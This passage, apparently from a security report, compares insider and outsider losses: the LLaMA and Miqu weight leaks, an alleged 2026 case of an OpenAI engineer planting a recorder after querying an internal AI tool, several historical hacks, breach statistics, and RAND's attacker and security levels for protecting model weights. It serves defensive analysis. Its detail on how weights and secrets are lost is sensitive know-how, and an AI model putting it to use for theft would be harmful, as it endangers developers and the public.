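Calling thousands of strangers insiders stretches the word. An employer can run background checks, watch for warning signs and dismiss people, but Meta could hardly have done this for 4,000 researchers at universities and laboratories around the world. They were therefore harder to control than employees, yet their distance from the company did not limit what they could take. When Google became suspicious of Ding, it could search his activity history and lock his laptop. Meta could see a recipient's approved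 download of LLaMA, but anything that person did with the file afterwards happened on a computer Meta did not control.

Sharing weights with an organisation also adds insiders whom the developer may never have met. Mistral chose its early-access customers, but those customers decided which of their employees could reach the model. An approved university might keep its copy on a server that a whole department can use. The people able to leak the weights can therefore far outnumber the approved recipients, and an outside attacker can target whichever recipient has the weakest security.

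### How far the comparison goes

Meta intended many people to have LLaMA, so the leak is limited evidence about closely held models. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. They were probably right. If each of 4,000 recipients had a one in 1,000 chance of posting the files, the chance that at least one would do so was about 98%. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers and lets only a small group of employees read the weights has a much lower risk of a leak.

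Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but accessible to any malicious person who looked for it. Limiting access to approved people had failed to keep out those Meta most wanted to exclude. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems. Researchers would then not have received a copy, but this would have limited some of the research Meta wanted to encourage.

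Both companies had already given the weights to people outside the company, so neither leak tested a developer's internal security. The leaks are better evidence of what happens after a loss. Within days, strangers had made copies that the developers could not trace, and some were adapting the models to run on cheaper machines.

### Leaks, thefts and the public record

*The International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's statement because a leak by an authorised holder is different from a theft. Meta gave researchers the weights, and one researcher apparently shared them in breach of the terms. A thief takes a copy that the owner never gave them, and could be an outside hacker or an employee who is allowed to use the weights at work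 but copies them to a private computer.

The law doesn't always draw the line there. Manning had permission to read most of what she took, and the military courts still convicted her of stealing government property. Meta's notice to GitHub accused Presser of copyright infringement and unauthorised distribution, but did not mention theft. For a company protecting its weights, it matters more whether the leaked copy was already outside its systems. If it was, the company needed to choose recipients more carefully or give out no copies. Otherwise, something failed inside the company.

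The public record up to December 2025 therefore contains no confirmed case of an outsider breaking in and taking weights, or of an employee stealing them. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, also discusses theft mainly as a future danger, warning that adversaries who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. However, it isn't a register of incidents, so it can't settle whether a theft had occurred by then.

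The absence of confirmed thefts is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. LLaMA and Miqu are known cases because the leakers posted the weights, whereas a competitor or an intelligence service would keep stolen weights to itself. For the public to learn of such a theft, the developer would have to notice the copying, as Google long failed to do with Ding's documents, and then choose to announce an embarrassing loss. The record is more informative about public leaks of well-known models, because users can compare a leaked model with the original, as they did with LLaMA, or recognise its characteristic outputs, as they did with Miqu.

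## The OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder, 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him only with using or attempting to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, so the claims about his conduct below are allegations.

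Manning, Snowden and Ding mostly took files that their jobs let them open. If prosecutors are right, Alfozan's job got him into the building, but he needed a microphone to hear conversations in a room he had no permission to enter.

### The device behind the television

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at Meta and a logistics start-up before joining OpenAI in July 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* At OpenAI, he worked on the product team.

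The Justice Department identified the device as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board from a Chinese manufacturer, with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and memory-card storage (quoted in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026). Engineers use such boards to build prototypes. Someone had wrapped this one in toilet paper to disguise it and encrypted its contents.

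National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the criminal complaint. Investigators believe Alfozan planted the recorder around 28 September. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded him near the room several times, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. On 5 October, five days after staff found the device, the cameras allegedly recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building.

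A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing the engineer planting the recorder. That is hard to reconcile with the date staff found it. The complaint's version, in which he came back to check, makes more sense.

### Questions put to AI tools

Prosecutors say Alfozan prepared by using one of OpenAI's AI productivity tools, for about a month until 16 September, to ask about the company's buildings and meeting rooms, where executives sat, and meetings with outside partners.

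The tool was Codex, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Prosecutors told the court that he had repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly looked for information about a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on 9 September, and afterwards tried to find out more about the meeting, including from the company's internal Slack messages.

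Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building, installing and concealing recording equipment. Some concerned the same type of device that staff recovered from the conference room. Investigators connect the account to Alfozan because it shared several identifiers with his own. This inference is weaker evidence than a login in his name, so the defence could well contest it.

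The Codex queries are the best public evidence in this case of how open OpenAI's internal systems were to its staff. An engineer on the product team had no obvious need to know what Saudi officials had discussed with the company's leaders, yet he could at least ask a tool that worked with internal information. It is unclear how much he learned. If Codex searched only material his account could already open, it saved him time without adding to his access, much as Wget did for Manning.

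Saving time can matter a great deal, though. Organisations leave many documents and chat channels open to all staff partly because few people would find or read the sensitive parts. An assistant that can search all of them in response to a plain question weakens that protection. It also leaves a record of what each person asked, and investigators used Alfozan's.

### The Saudi contacts

In October prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody and described his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. The two had exchanged WhatsApp messages frequently through 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day he allegedly returned to the conference room. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.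 According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer, who planted bug in office, connected to Saudi Royal family*, Alfozan said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested.

These messages read like recruitment by a country that wants AI engineers. Prosecutors did not allege that the royal told him to install the device or steal information, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*, which relayed a CNBC report.

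Prosecutors also said he had been in touch in August and September with people at the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The Financial Times had reported that Alswaha attended a round table hosted by Alfozan during a visit to San Francisco that September. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. Someone in that position could know ministers without spying for them, so the contacts alone prove little. They look more serious alongside his alleged questions about the ministry's meeting with OpenAI, because he apparently wanted the company's side of a conversation with officials he knew.

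His travel plans raised further suspicion. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October for himself, his wife and their three-month-old son. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had first paid for their tickets, and that a Saudi military official booked them onto a different flight, to Qatar, when the original was cancelled. His lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to come back, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

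Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, finding "a significant risk" that Alfozan would flee. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* reported that Tse also found the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bail notable. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, objected to the attention given to his client's origins. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National. He stressed that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording statute and had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

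### Hundreds of audio files

Prosecutors added to the allegations in a court filing on 23 November, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said many of these involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets". Someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, and used AI to transcribe some of them. Alfozan appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, Bloomberg's report of the filing in The Straits Times, adds that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document with terms for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

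Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of audio in total, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that the engineer had recorded many meetings that he did not attend and had no right to attend.

If he planted the recorder around 28 September and staff found it on 30 September, that placement can't explain the recordings made throughout the month. He may have used the same device earlier, or used others. Prosecutors said his phone contained photographs of other concealed devices and electronic equipment in OpenAI's offices, which would fit either explanation.

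The defence has described Alfozan as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. An engineer might plausibly build a recorder for fun, but it is harder to explain cataloguing and transcribing dozens of other people's meetings that way, if prosecutors can show that he did it. His lawyer also argued that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had been open with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone.

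### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest and said it had coordinated the timing with federal investigators. In a post on X, the company said that "at this time" it had no indications of him "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data".

The statement covers three kinds of material but not what people said in meetings, so it doesn't conflict with the November filing, which concerns recordings and a photographed document. OpenAI reached this finding itself in October, before prosecutors described the contents of his computer. The company has better information than anyone else about who opened its weights, but it has a strong interest in reassuring customers and investors. Google's first inquiry into Ding missed most of what he had taken, so an early finding of "no indications" deserves some caution.

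OpenAI also said that it had used its internal AI models to identify the person who planted the device and trace the device's origins. This account also comes from the company, which sells AI models. The complaint relies on camera footage and records of searches. Both accounts could be true, because a model could have helped staff search those records, but the footage would probably have led investigators to him anyway.

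### From custody to bond

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Eleven days later, Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, set the trial date after the defence asked for a speedy trial. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria was worried the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should, and that prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. Prosecutors were also contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

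The existing charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It is much easier to prove than economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, because prosecutors don't need to show who the recordings were for or that the conversations contained trade secrets.

On 24 November Tse reversed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence that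 Alfozan had spied for the Saudi government. Alfozan was to put up $500,000 himself, with three long-term friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to abandon the United States. A hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

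### Access by degrees

Alfozan counts as an insider because OpenAI had authorised him to be in its offices and use its systems. His access to what he allegedly wanted was only partial, and it differed at each step:

| Step | What his job allowed | What he allegedly added |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the offices | Entry as an employee | Nothing |
| Choosing a room and a time | Use of an internal AI tool | Questions unrelated to his work |
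| Entering the conference room | No authorisation | Walking in anyway |
| Hearing the meetings | No invitation | A hidden recorder |
| Keeping the material | Nothing | A personal computer and an online storage account |

An outside spy would have had to get into the building, find the right room, and return for the device, all without a reason to be there. Even partial access removed much of that difficulty, because an employee can walk past a conference room several times a week without seeming out of place.

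The public accounts differ on how much skill the rest took, with the Straits Times calling the recorder sophisticated and the Financial Times calling it rudimentary. The parts were ordinary and an engineer could assemble them, but encrypting the contents and working out how to listen remotely take more knowledge than putting files on a disc. None of this required him to break into a computer. If the alleged chatbot queries were his, he looked up some of what he needed as he went.

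OpenAI did not allow the engineer in the room, which is the main rule against this kind of loss, but the rule evidently did not physically keep him out. A locked door that recorded each entry would have made planting the device harder. Blocking the television's USB ports would have stopped only this version, since a recorder can run on a battery. Regular searches of sensitive rooms work against most kinds of recorder without getting in the way of anyone's job, and the Financial Times reported that staff found this one in a routine check. That was quick compared with the ten months Snowden had or the 19 months before Google found Ding's uploads, but if prosecutors are right, weeks of conversations were already on a personal laptop by then. Searching the room would also have done nothing about the photographed document.

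A hidden microphone can record discussions of how a company plans to train its next model, what has failed and which partners it is pursuing, though it can't collect model weights. Companies that guard their weights closely may still discuss these things in rooms where someone could hide a recorder.

Another dispute between AI companies involves the more familiar method of copying files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential material about its AI technology from his work laptop to storage he controlled. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, but the alleged conduct resembles Ding's.

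## Outside attackers against similar targets

Manning, Snowden and Ding took a lot with little hacking skill, but that alone doesn't show that skilled outsiders do worse. Outsiders have broken into Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, a worm has spread through American military networks, and somebody obtained secret hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has stood trial for any of these intrusions. The public information about them comes mostly from the victims or unnamed sources and is less detailed than the record on the insiders.

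### A worm on classified military networks

In autumn 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread through the US military's networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that it started when somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

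The worm, Agent.btz, was unsophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) described it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk. It copied itself onto removable drives and from there onto the next computer. According to remarks by Lynn recorded by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS), it reached the classified network because someone used a thumb drive to carry data over from the unclassified one. Manning later used compact discs to carry data in the other direction.

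No public evidence shows that the worm's makers got any data out. Agent.btz could search a computer for data and send it to a remote server, but the classified networks had almost no connection to the internet. Its makers might not have known that it had reached those networks. An officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected, whether any had got out and who had received it. It is also unclear how long the worm ran before anyone noticed.

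Even so, Lynn called Agent.btz "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever", the Associated Press (2010) reported on 25 August. WikiLeaks had begun publishing Manning's incident reports from Afghanistan a month earlier. Lynn may have been counting only intrusions from outside, but Manning, a junior analyst, had taken far more documents than the worm is known to have taken. The main harm from Agent.btz was disruption. The military took nearly 14 months to remove it. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, said he asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

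Agent.btz is weak evidence about skilled attackers, because some of the officers who fought it doubted that a spy agency was responsible. Lynn insisted it was tied to one, though he agreed it wasn't the most capable threat. In 2016 the US government listed Agent.btz among names it connected with Russian intelligence. If Lynn was right, a spy service got onto classified networks with a crude tool because someone with legitimate access carried it there.

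The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The Washington Post, quoted in emptywheel (2011), observed that the new defences did not stop the transfer of files to WikiLeaks.

### Operation Aurora at Google

Google suffered a much more capable attack, which security researchers named Operation Aurora. In *A new approach to China* (2010), the company said that in mid-December 2009 it had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies.

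Google thought a primary aim of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They apparently got into only two accounts, and saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the messages. Google also found that other intruders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of activists and their supporters without breaking into Google. These intruders had the same access as the users, probably because they had tricked users into giving up passwords or infected their computers.

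In April 2010 the New York Times, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the attackers had stolen a program called Gaia, which let millions of users sign in once to use almost all of Google's web services. According to the article, which Microsoft's *More details on the Google cyberattack* quotes, the theft began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a malicious website, which gave the attackers control of the employee's computer. They moved from there to the computers of developers in California and then to a store of source code. The raid on Gaia took less than two days. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* noted that the thieves did not take users' passwords but might find a weakness in the code that Google had missed.

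Aurora's attackers needed far more skill than Ding. They exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed, knew whom to send the message to, and could find their way through an unfamiliar network. If the report about Gaia is right, they also took something more sensitive than anything in Ding's collection, since a weakness in the login system could have exposed users' accounts across Google's services. Ding took more pages, but what he took was not more valuable.

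The comparison does favour Ding on time. The raid and its discovery both happened in December, so Google noticed it within about two weeks, whereas it took 19 months to notice Ding's main uploads. But early detection could not do much against a raid that took under two days. Google said in January 2010 that it had already used what it learned to strengthen its systems, though defences against break-ins would have done little to stop an engineer like Ding.

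### The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools

The Shadow Brokers started posting the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. In April 2017 they released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The following month criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. No one has shown that Manning's or Snowden's files caused as much direct harm to strangers.

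Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. One possibility is that an insider supplied them. Two weeks after the first post, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer. Agents seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it classified. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

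Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operator had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and Russian hackers had found them. In 2019 Symantec reported that a group linked to China had used versions of some of the tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The company thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. When an agency uses tools on other people's computers, outsiders can obtain them without entering the agency's own network.

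The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so three years may have passed between the loss and the publication. Reuters' sources said the operator had admitted the mistake shortly after making it, so the NSA may have known of the loss long before the files were published.

The Shadow Brokers case could change the result of the comparison, but it can't count for either side until someone establishes the source of the tools. If hackers broke into the NSA and took them, it would be the strongest counterexample here, because outsiders would have reached secrets at least as closely guarded as Snowden's. If Martin or another insider supplied them, it would be one more insider case. The theory about the operator involves both a careless insider and a skilled outsider.

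### OpenAI's forum and Microsoft's email

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and had taken nothing about customers or partners. The method and length of the intrusion are not public.

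The hacker used skill to get into an employee forum that OpenAI opens to many of its staff when they join. The material Alfozan allegedly recorded was harder to get, even for an employee.

Microsoft, an AI developer and OpenAI's long-standing partner, suffered two separate intrusions involving email. In one, which began in late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on Microsoft accounts until they got into an old test account that had no second login check. They used the test environment's far-reaching permissions to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, and copied some messages and attached documents. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after the intrusion began. In March it said that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code and internal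 systems.

The other intrusion, earlier in 2023, affected Microsoft's customers. A group that Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. From mid-May, the group read email at about 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. State Department staff noticed unusual activity a month later, after the group had taken about 60,000 of the department's emails. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

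The State Department allows an unusually direct comparison because it lost data to both outsiders and an insider. The outsiders used a stolen Microsoft signing key, probably among the most valuable things a hacker could take from the company, and got 60,000 unclassified emails. Manning used a free download program and got about 250,000 cables, many of them classified. The two groups that attacked Microsoft also differed greatly in the skill they used to get in. Russian intelligence guessed passwords, a basic technique, and still reached the executives' inboxes because of the permissions attached to one forgotten account.

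### What the breach counts measure

Across organisations in general, outsiders cause far more breaches than insiders. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders accounted for 88% of them and insiders for 12%, down from 18% in the previous edition.

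Most of those insiders did not mean to cause a loss. Errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, caused 1,750 breaches, while deliberate misuse of access caused 766, or under 4% of the total. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the deliberate cases, as when employees send files to a personal email account so they can work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%. If those shares held for all 766 cases, only about 30 of the 22,000 breaches would involve spying by an insider.

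Verizon also defines insiders more narrowly than this report does, counting former employees as outsiders and putting business partners in a separate category. Its insiders would probably not include the researcher who apparently posted LLaMA, or someone who used an old account after leaving a job. The share of breaches involving insiders also varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts it at 19% in healthcare, 5% in manufacturing, and 11% in the information industry, which is the closest match for an AI company.

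These percentages don't measure how much anyone lost. A count of breaches gives a clerk who mails a letter to the wrong patient the same weight as Snowden. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, and Verizon acknowledges that a very common type of attack may be overrepresented in its data. Its analysts also say that a malicious employee can occasionally do as much damage as an outside attacker, or more. The cases here are consistent with that, but the breach counts cannot confirm or refute it.

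The 88% figure is also a poor measure of how dangerous any one person is. As Verizon notes, every organisation has more people outside it than inside. A company with 5,000 employees faces millions of potential outside attackers, most of whom will never try, so even if insiders cause only a small share of breaches, the average insider could pose a much higher risk than the average outsider.

North Korea has capable hackers, and it has also sent people to apply for jobs. Verizon describes North Koreans who use stolen identities to get remote technical work, while accomplices near the employer keep the company laptops running. It very roughly estimates their number in the low thousands. Some became top performers, and other researchers have seen them applying for jobs in AI. Most of them seem to be after wages, and Verizon could not substantiate claims that they open the way for state hackers.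 If one of them did steal a company's secrets, the theft would involve an insider by any definition, even though a foreign government had arranged it from the start.

### Which losses become public

As with the leaked AI models, the largest leaks of government secrets are well known partly because the leakers shared what they took. An intelligence service keeps quiet whether it uses a hacker or an employee, so the known cases largely leave out successful spies of both kinds. They probably leave out a larger share of the outsiders, because many insiders leak in order to publish, while most skilled state hackers try to collect secrets without being noticed.

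Victims also keep intrusions quiet. The public learned of the intrusion into OpenAI's forum more than a year after the company told its staff, and only because people talked to a newspaper. When Google disclosed an attack on itself in 2010, it called doing so an "unusual step". Verizon warns that its data is less likely to include classified breaches than publicly disclosed ones, and that many victims don't yet know they have been breached.

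RAND had the same problem when it listed ways to steal a model. It generally looked for public evidence that somebody had used each method successfully. For a few advanced methods, it relied instead on several experts who testified that real cases existed, though the evidence was not public. Some states use these methods, so the most sophisticated attacks are the least likely to appear in a comparison like this.

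Quiet insiders are hard to count as well. When people with access to sensitive data resign or lose their jobs, Verizon recommends a simple review of their recent activity. It says such reviews have caught numerous breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden until somebody misused the data. Companies that skip the review, and don't get a tip as Google did about Ding, may never learn about similar thefts.

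Selecting insiders who had taken a great deal, then looking for outsiders who had attacked the same targets, introduces another bias. A list that started with the largest outside thefts would look different. In 2015, for example, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. No insider case described here involved personal records on that scale.

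### How far access outweighed skill

With those gaps in mind, the known losses at each target compare as follows:

| Target | Insider's haul and time before discovery | Outsiders' haul and time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| US military networks | Manning: about 500,000 incident reports; several months | Agent.btz: nothing confirmed; time unclear |
| State Department messages | Manning: 250,000 cables; about two months | Users of the stolen Microsoft key: 60,000 emails; about a month |
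| Google | Ding: 1,255 documents; 19 months | Aurora: reportedly the Gaia login software; about two weeks or less |
| NSA | Snowden: about 1.5 million documents by the government's count; ten months | Shadow Brokers: hacking tools, source unknown; up to three years |
| OpenAI | Alfozan (alleged): dozens of recordings; weeks | Forum hacker: details of technology; time not public |

The comparison supports the claim best for the amount of data taken. At the military and the State Department, Manning took much more than outsiders are known to have taken, and her methods were far simpler than forging login tokens. The insiders also tended to go unnoticed for longer, although five targets are too few to establish a pattern. Extra time helps with stealing anything large, because someone who looks like an ordinary user can copy it slowly.

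The claim that insiders took more is much weaker when the thefts are compared by value. Ding's design documents were probably less sensitive than Google's login software, and the NSA's tools caused worldwide damage whether an insider or an outsider took them. The table does not support a general rule that insiders take more than skilled outsiders. At the NSA and OpenAI, the public facts do not show whether insiders or outsiders did more damage. The cases better support a more modest claim, that people with little hacking skill and the right access have taken as much as some very capable outsiders, and occasionally far more.

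The Aurora attackers used their skill to reach source code that Google's developers could already open, and the forged tokens made Microsoft's servers treat strangers as legitimate users. Once inside, an attacker may easily gain more access. Verizon cites assessments in which, at 16% of organisations, someone with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. Every employee has such an account from the first day, and an outsider may get one by sending a single convincing message.

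## How RAND's five-tier scheme places insiders

In 2024 RAND sorted the attackers who might steal an AI model's weights into five levels and put insiders on the third, alongside criminal hacking groups. That level is a poor fit for someone like Manning, who had far less hacking skill than a criminal gang and far more access. Any scheme that ranks attackers from weak to strong will have this problem, because no single level reflects both little skill and extensive access.

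RAND defined five kinds of attacker, listed the methods they might use, estimated each kind's chance of success with each method, and described a level of protection to match each kind. It drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines each level of operational capacity (OC) by the size of the operation an attacker could mount:

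| Level | RAND's title | People and time | Budget for the operation | Access beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with much less | Up to $1 million | None for syndicates, significant for insiders |
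| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Not specified |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Not specified, though RAND mentions access developed over decades |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes whatever the attacker has already built. The best-equipped states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum. The titles are examples, and the full definitions take precedence over them.

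RAND acknowledged that it had simplified attackers' varied attributes, including prior access, "into a single scale". It called the categories "monotonic" because each includes the capacities of those below it.

### Scoring 38 methods

RAND then estimated how well each kind of attacker could use each of its 38 methods of attack. The scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a band of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

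| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Placing a malicious portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A score describes one operation against one target, so the chance that at least one group succeeds is higher if many try. The imagined target is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

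These numbers are much rougher than they look in a table. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They largely agreed about digital attacks but disagreed widely about bribery, physical intrusion and similar methods. The 4 for bribery is therefore less certain than the 4 for exploiting an unknown flaw, and the estimates for the methods most closely tied to insiders are among the least certain.

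### From scores to security levels

A system at a given security level (SL) can withstand attackers in the OC category of the same number. RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

RAND put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack method it counters. Amateurs and lone professionals score 1 for bribery and OC3 attackers score 4, so defences against bribery start at SL3. Defences against planted job candidates start at SL4, because OC3 attackers score only 1 for that method.

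RAND adjusted the rule's results with its experts. For example, amateurs score 2 for placing a malicious portable device, which under the rule would call for defences at SL1, but routine sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should have every measure from SL1 and SL2.

Because of this rule, when RAND assigned disgruntled employees to OC3, it also largely settled that a company working up the levels would reach the main defences against them at SL3. If RAND had treated them as a risk that every organisation faces from the start, some of those defences would belong at lower levels.

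### Where insiders fall

RAND's definition of OC3 includes insiders with significantly fewer resources and less expertise than the ten professionals, but with "significant access to sensitive organization resources". Its example is a senior member of the research team.

Insider access alone moves Manning and Ding up two levels, to OC3. Without it, they would belong in OC1, since each worked alone, spent almost nothing and copied files with everyday computer skills. Snowden might reach OC2 without his access, because he found a gap in the NSA's logging.

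The definition covers insiders "within the organization", so it leaves out the outside recipients who apparently leaked LLaMA and Miqu. RAND considered models that another organisation runs on its own machines, and it listed vendors with access to information as a route for attackers. But a recipient who breaks the terms of access has no obvious place among the five levels.

RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model for SL2, but in its notes on that level it calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A company can therefore meet the SL2 benchmark in full and still be exposed to one of its largest risks.

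An SL2 company still has some defences against its own staff. The SL1 benchmark already includes least privilege and a log of access to sensitive material. SL2 adds monitoring of copies across the network and a rule that weights stay on servers, never on local devices. These measures would hinder an employee who tried to copy weights to a laptop. SL3 is the first level to include multi-party authorisation and a dedicated insider-threat programme.

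At least some leading developers were probably in this position not long ago. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards the highest level. This was her own estimate, made in May 2025, because companies do not publish their levels. A company finishing SL2 may also have protections against insiders that the benchmark does not require.

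### An attacker who is both

Grouping insiders with syndicates also affects the scores, because RAND bases each OC3 score on whichever actor in the category is most capable of that attack. The 4 for finding an unknown flaw must describe the syndicate, since an employee with no hacking skill would have almost no chance. For other methods, the insider may be the more capable of the two.

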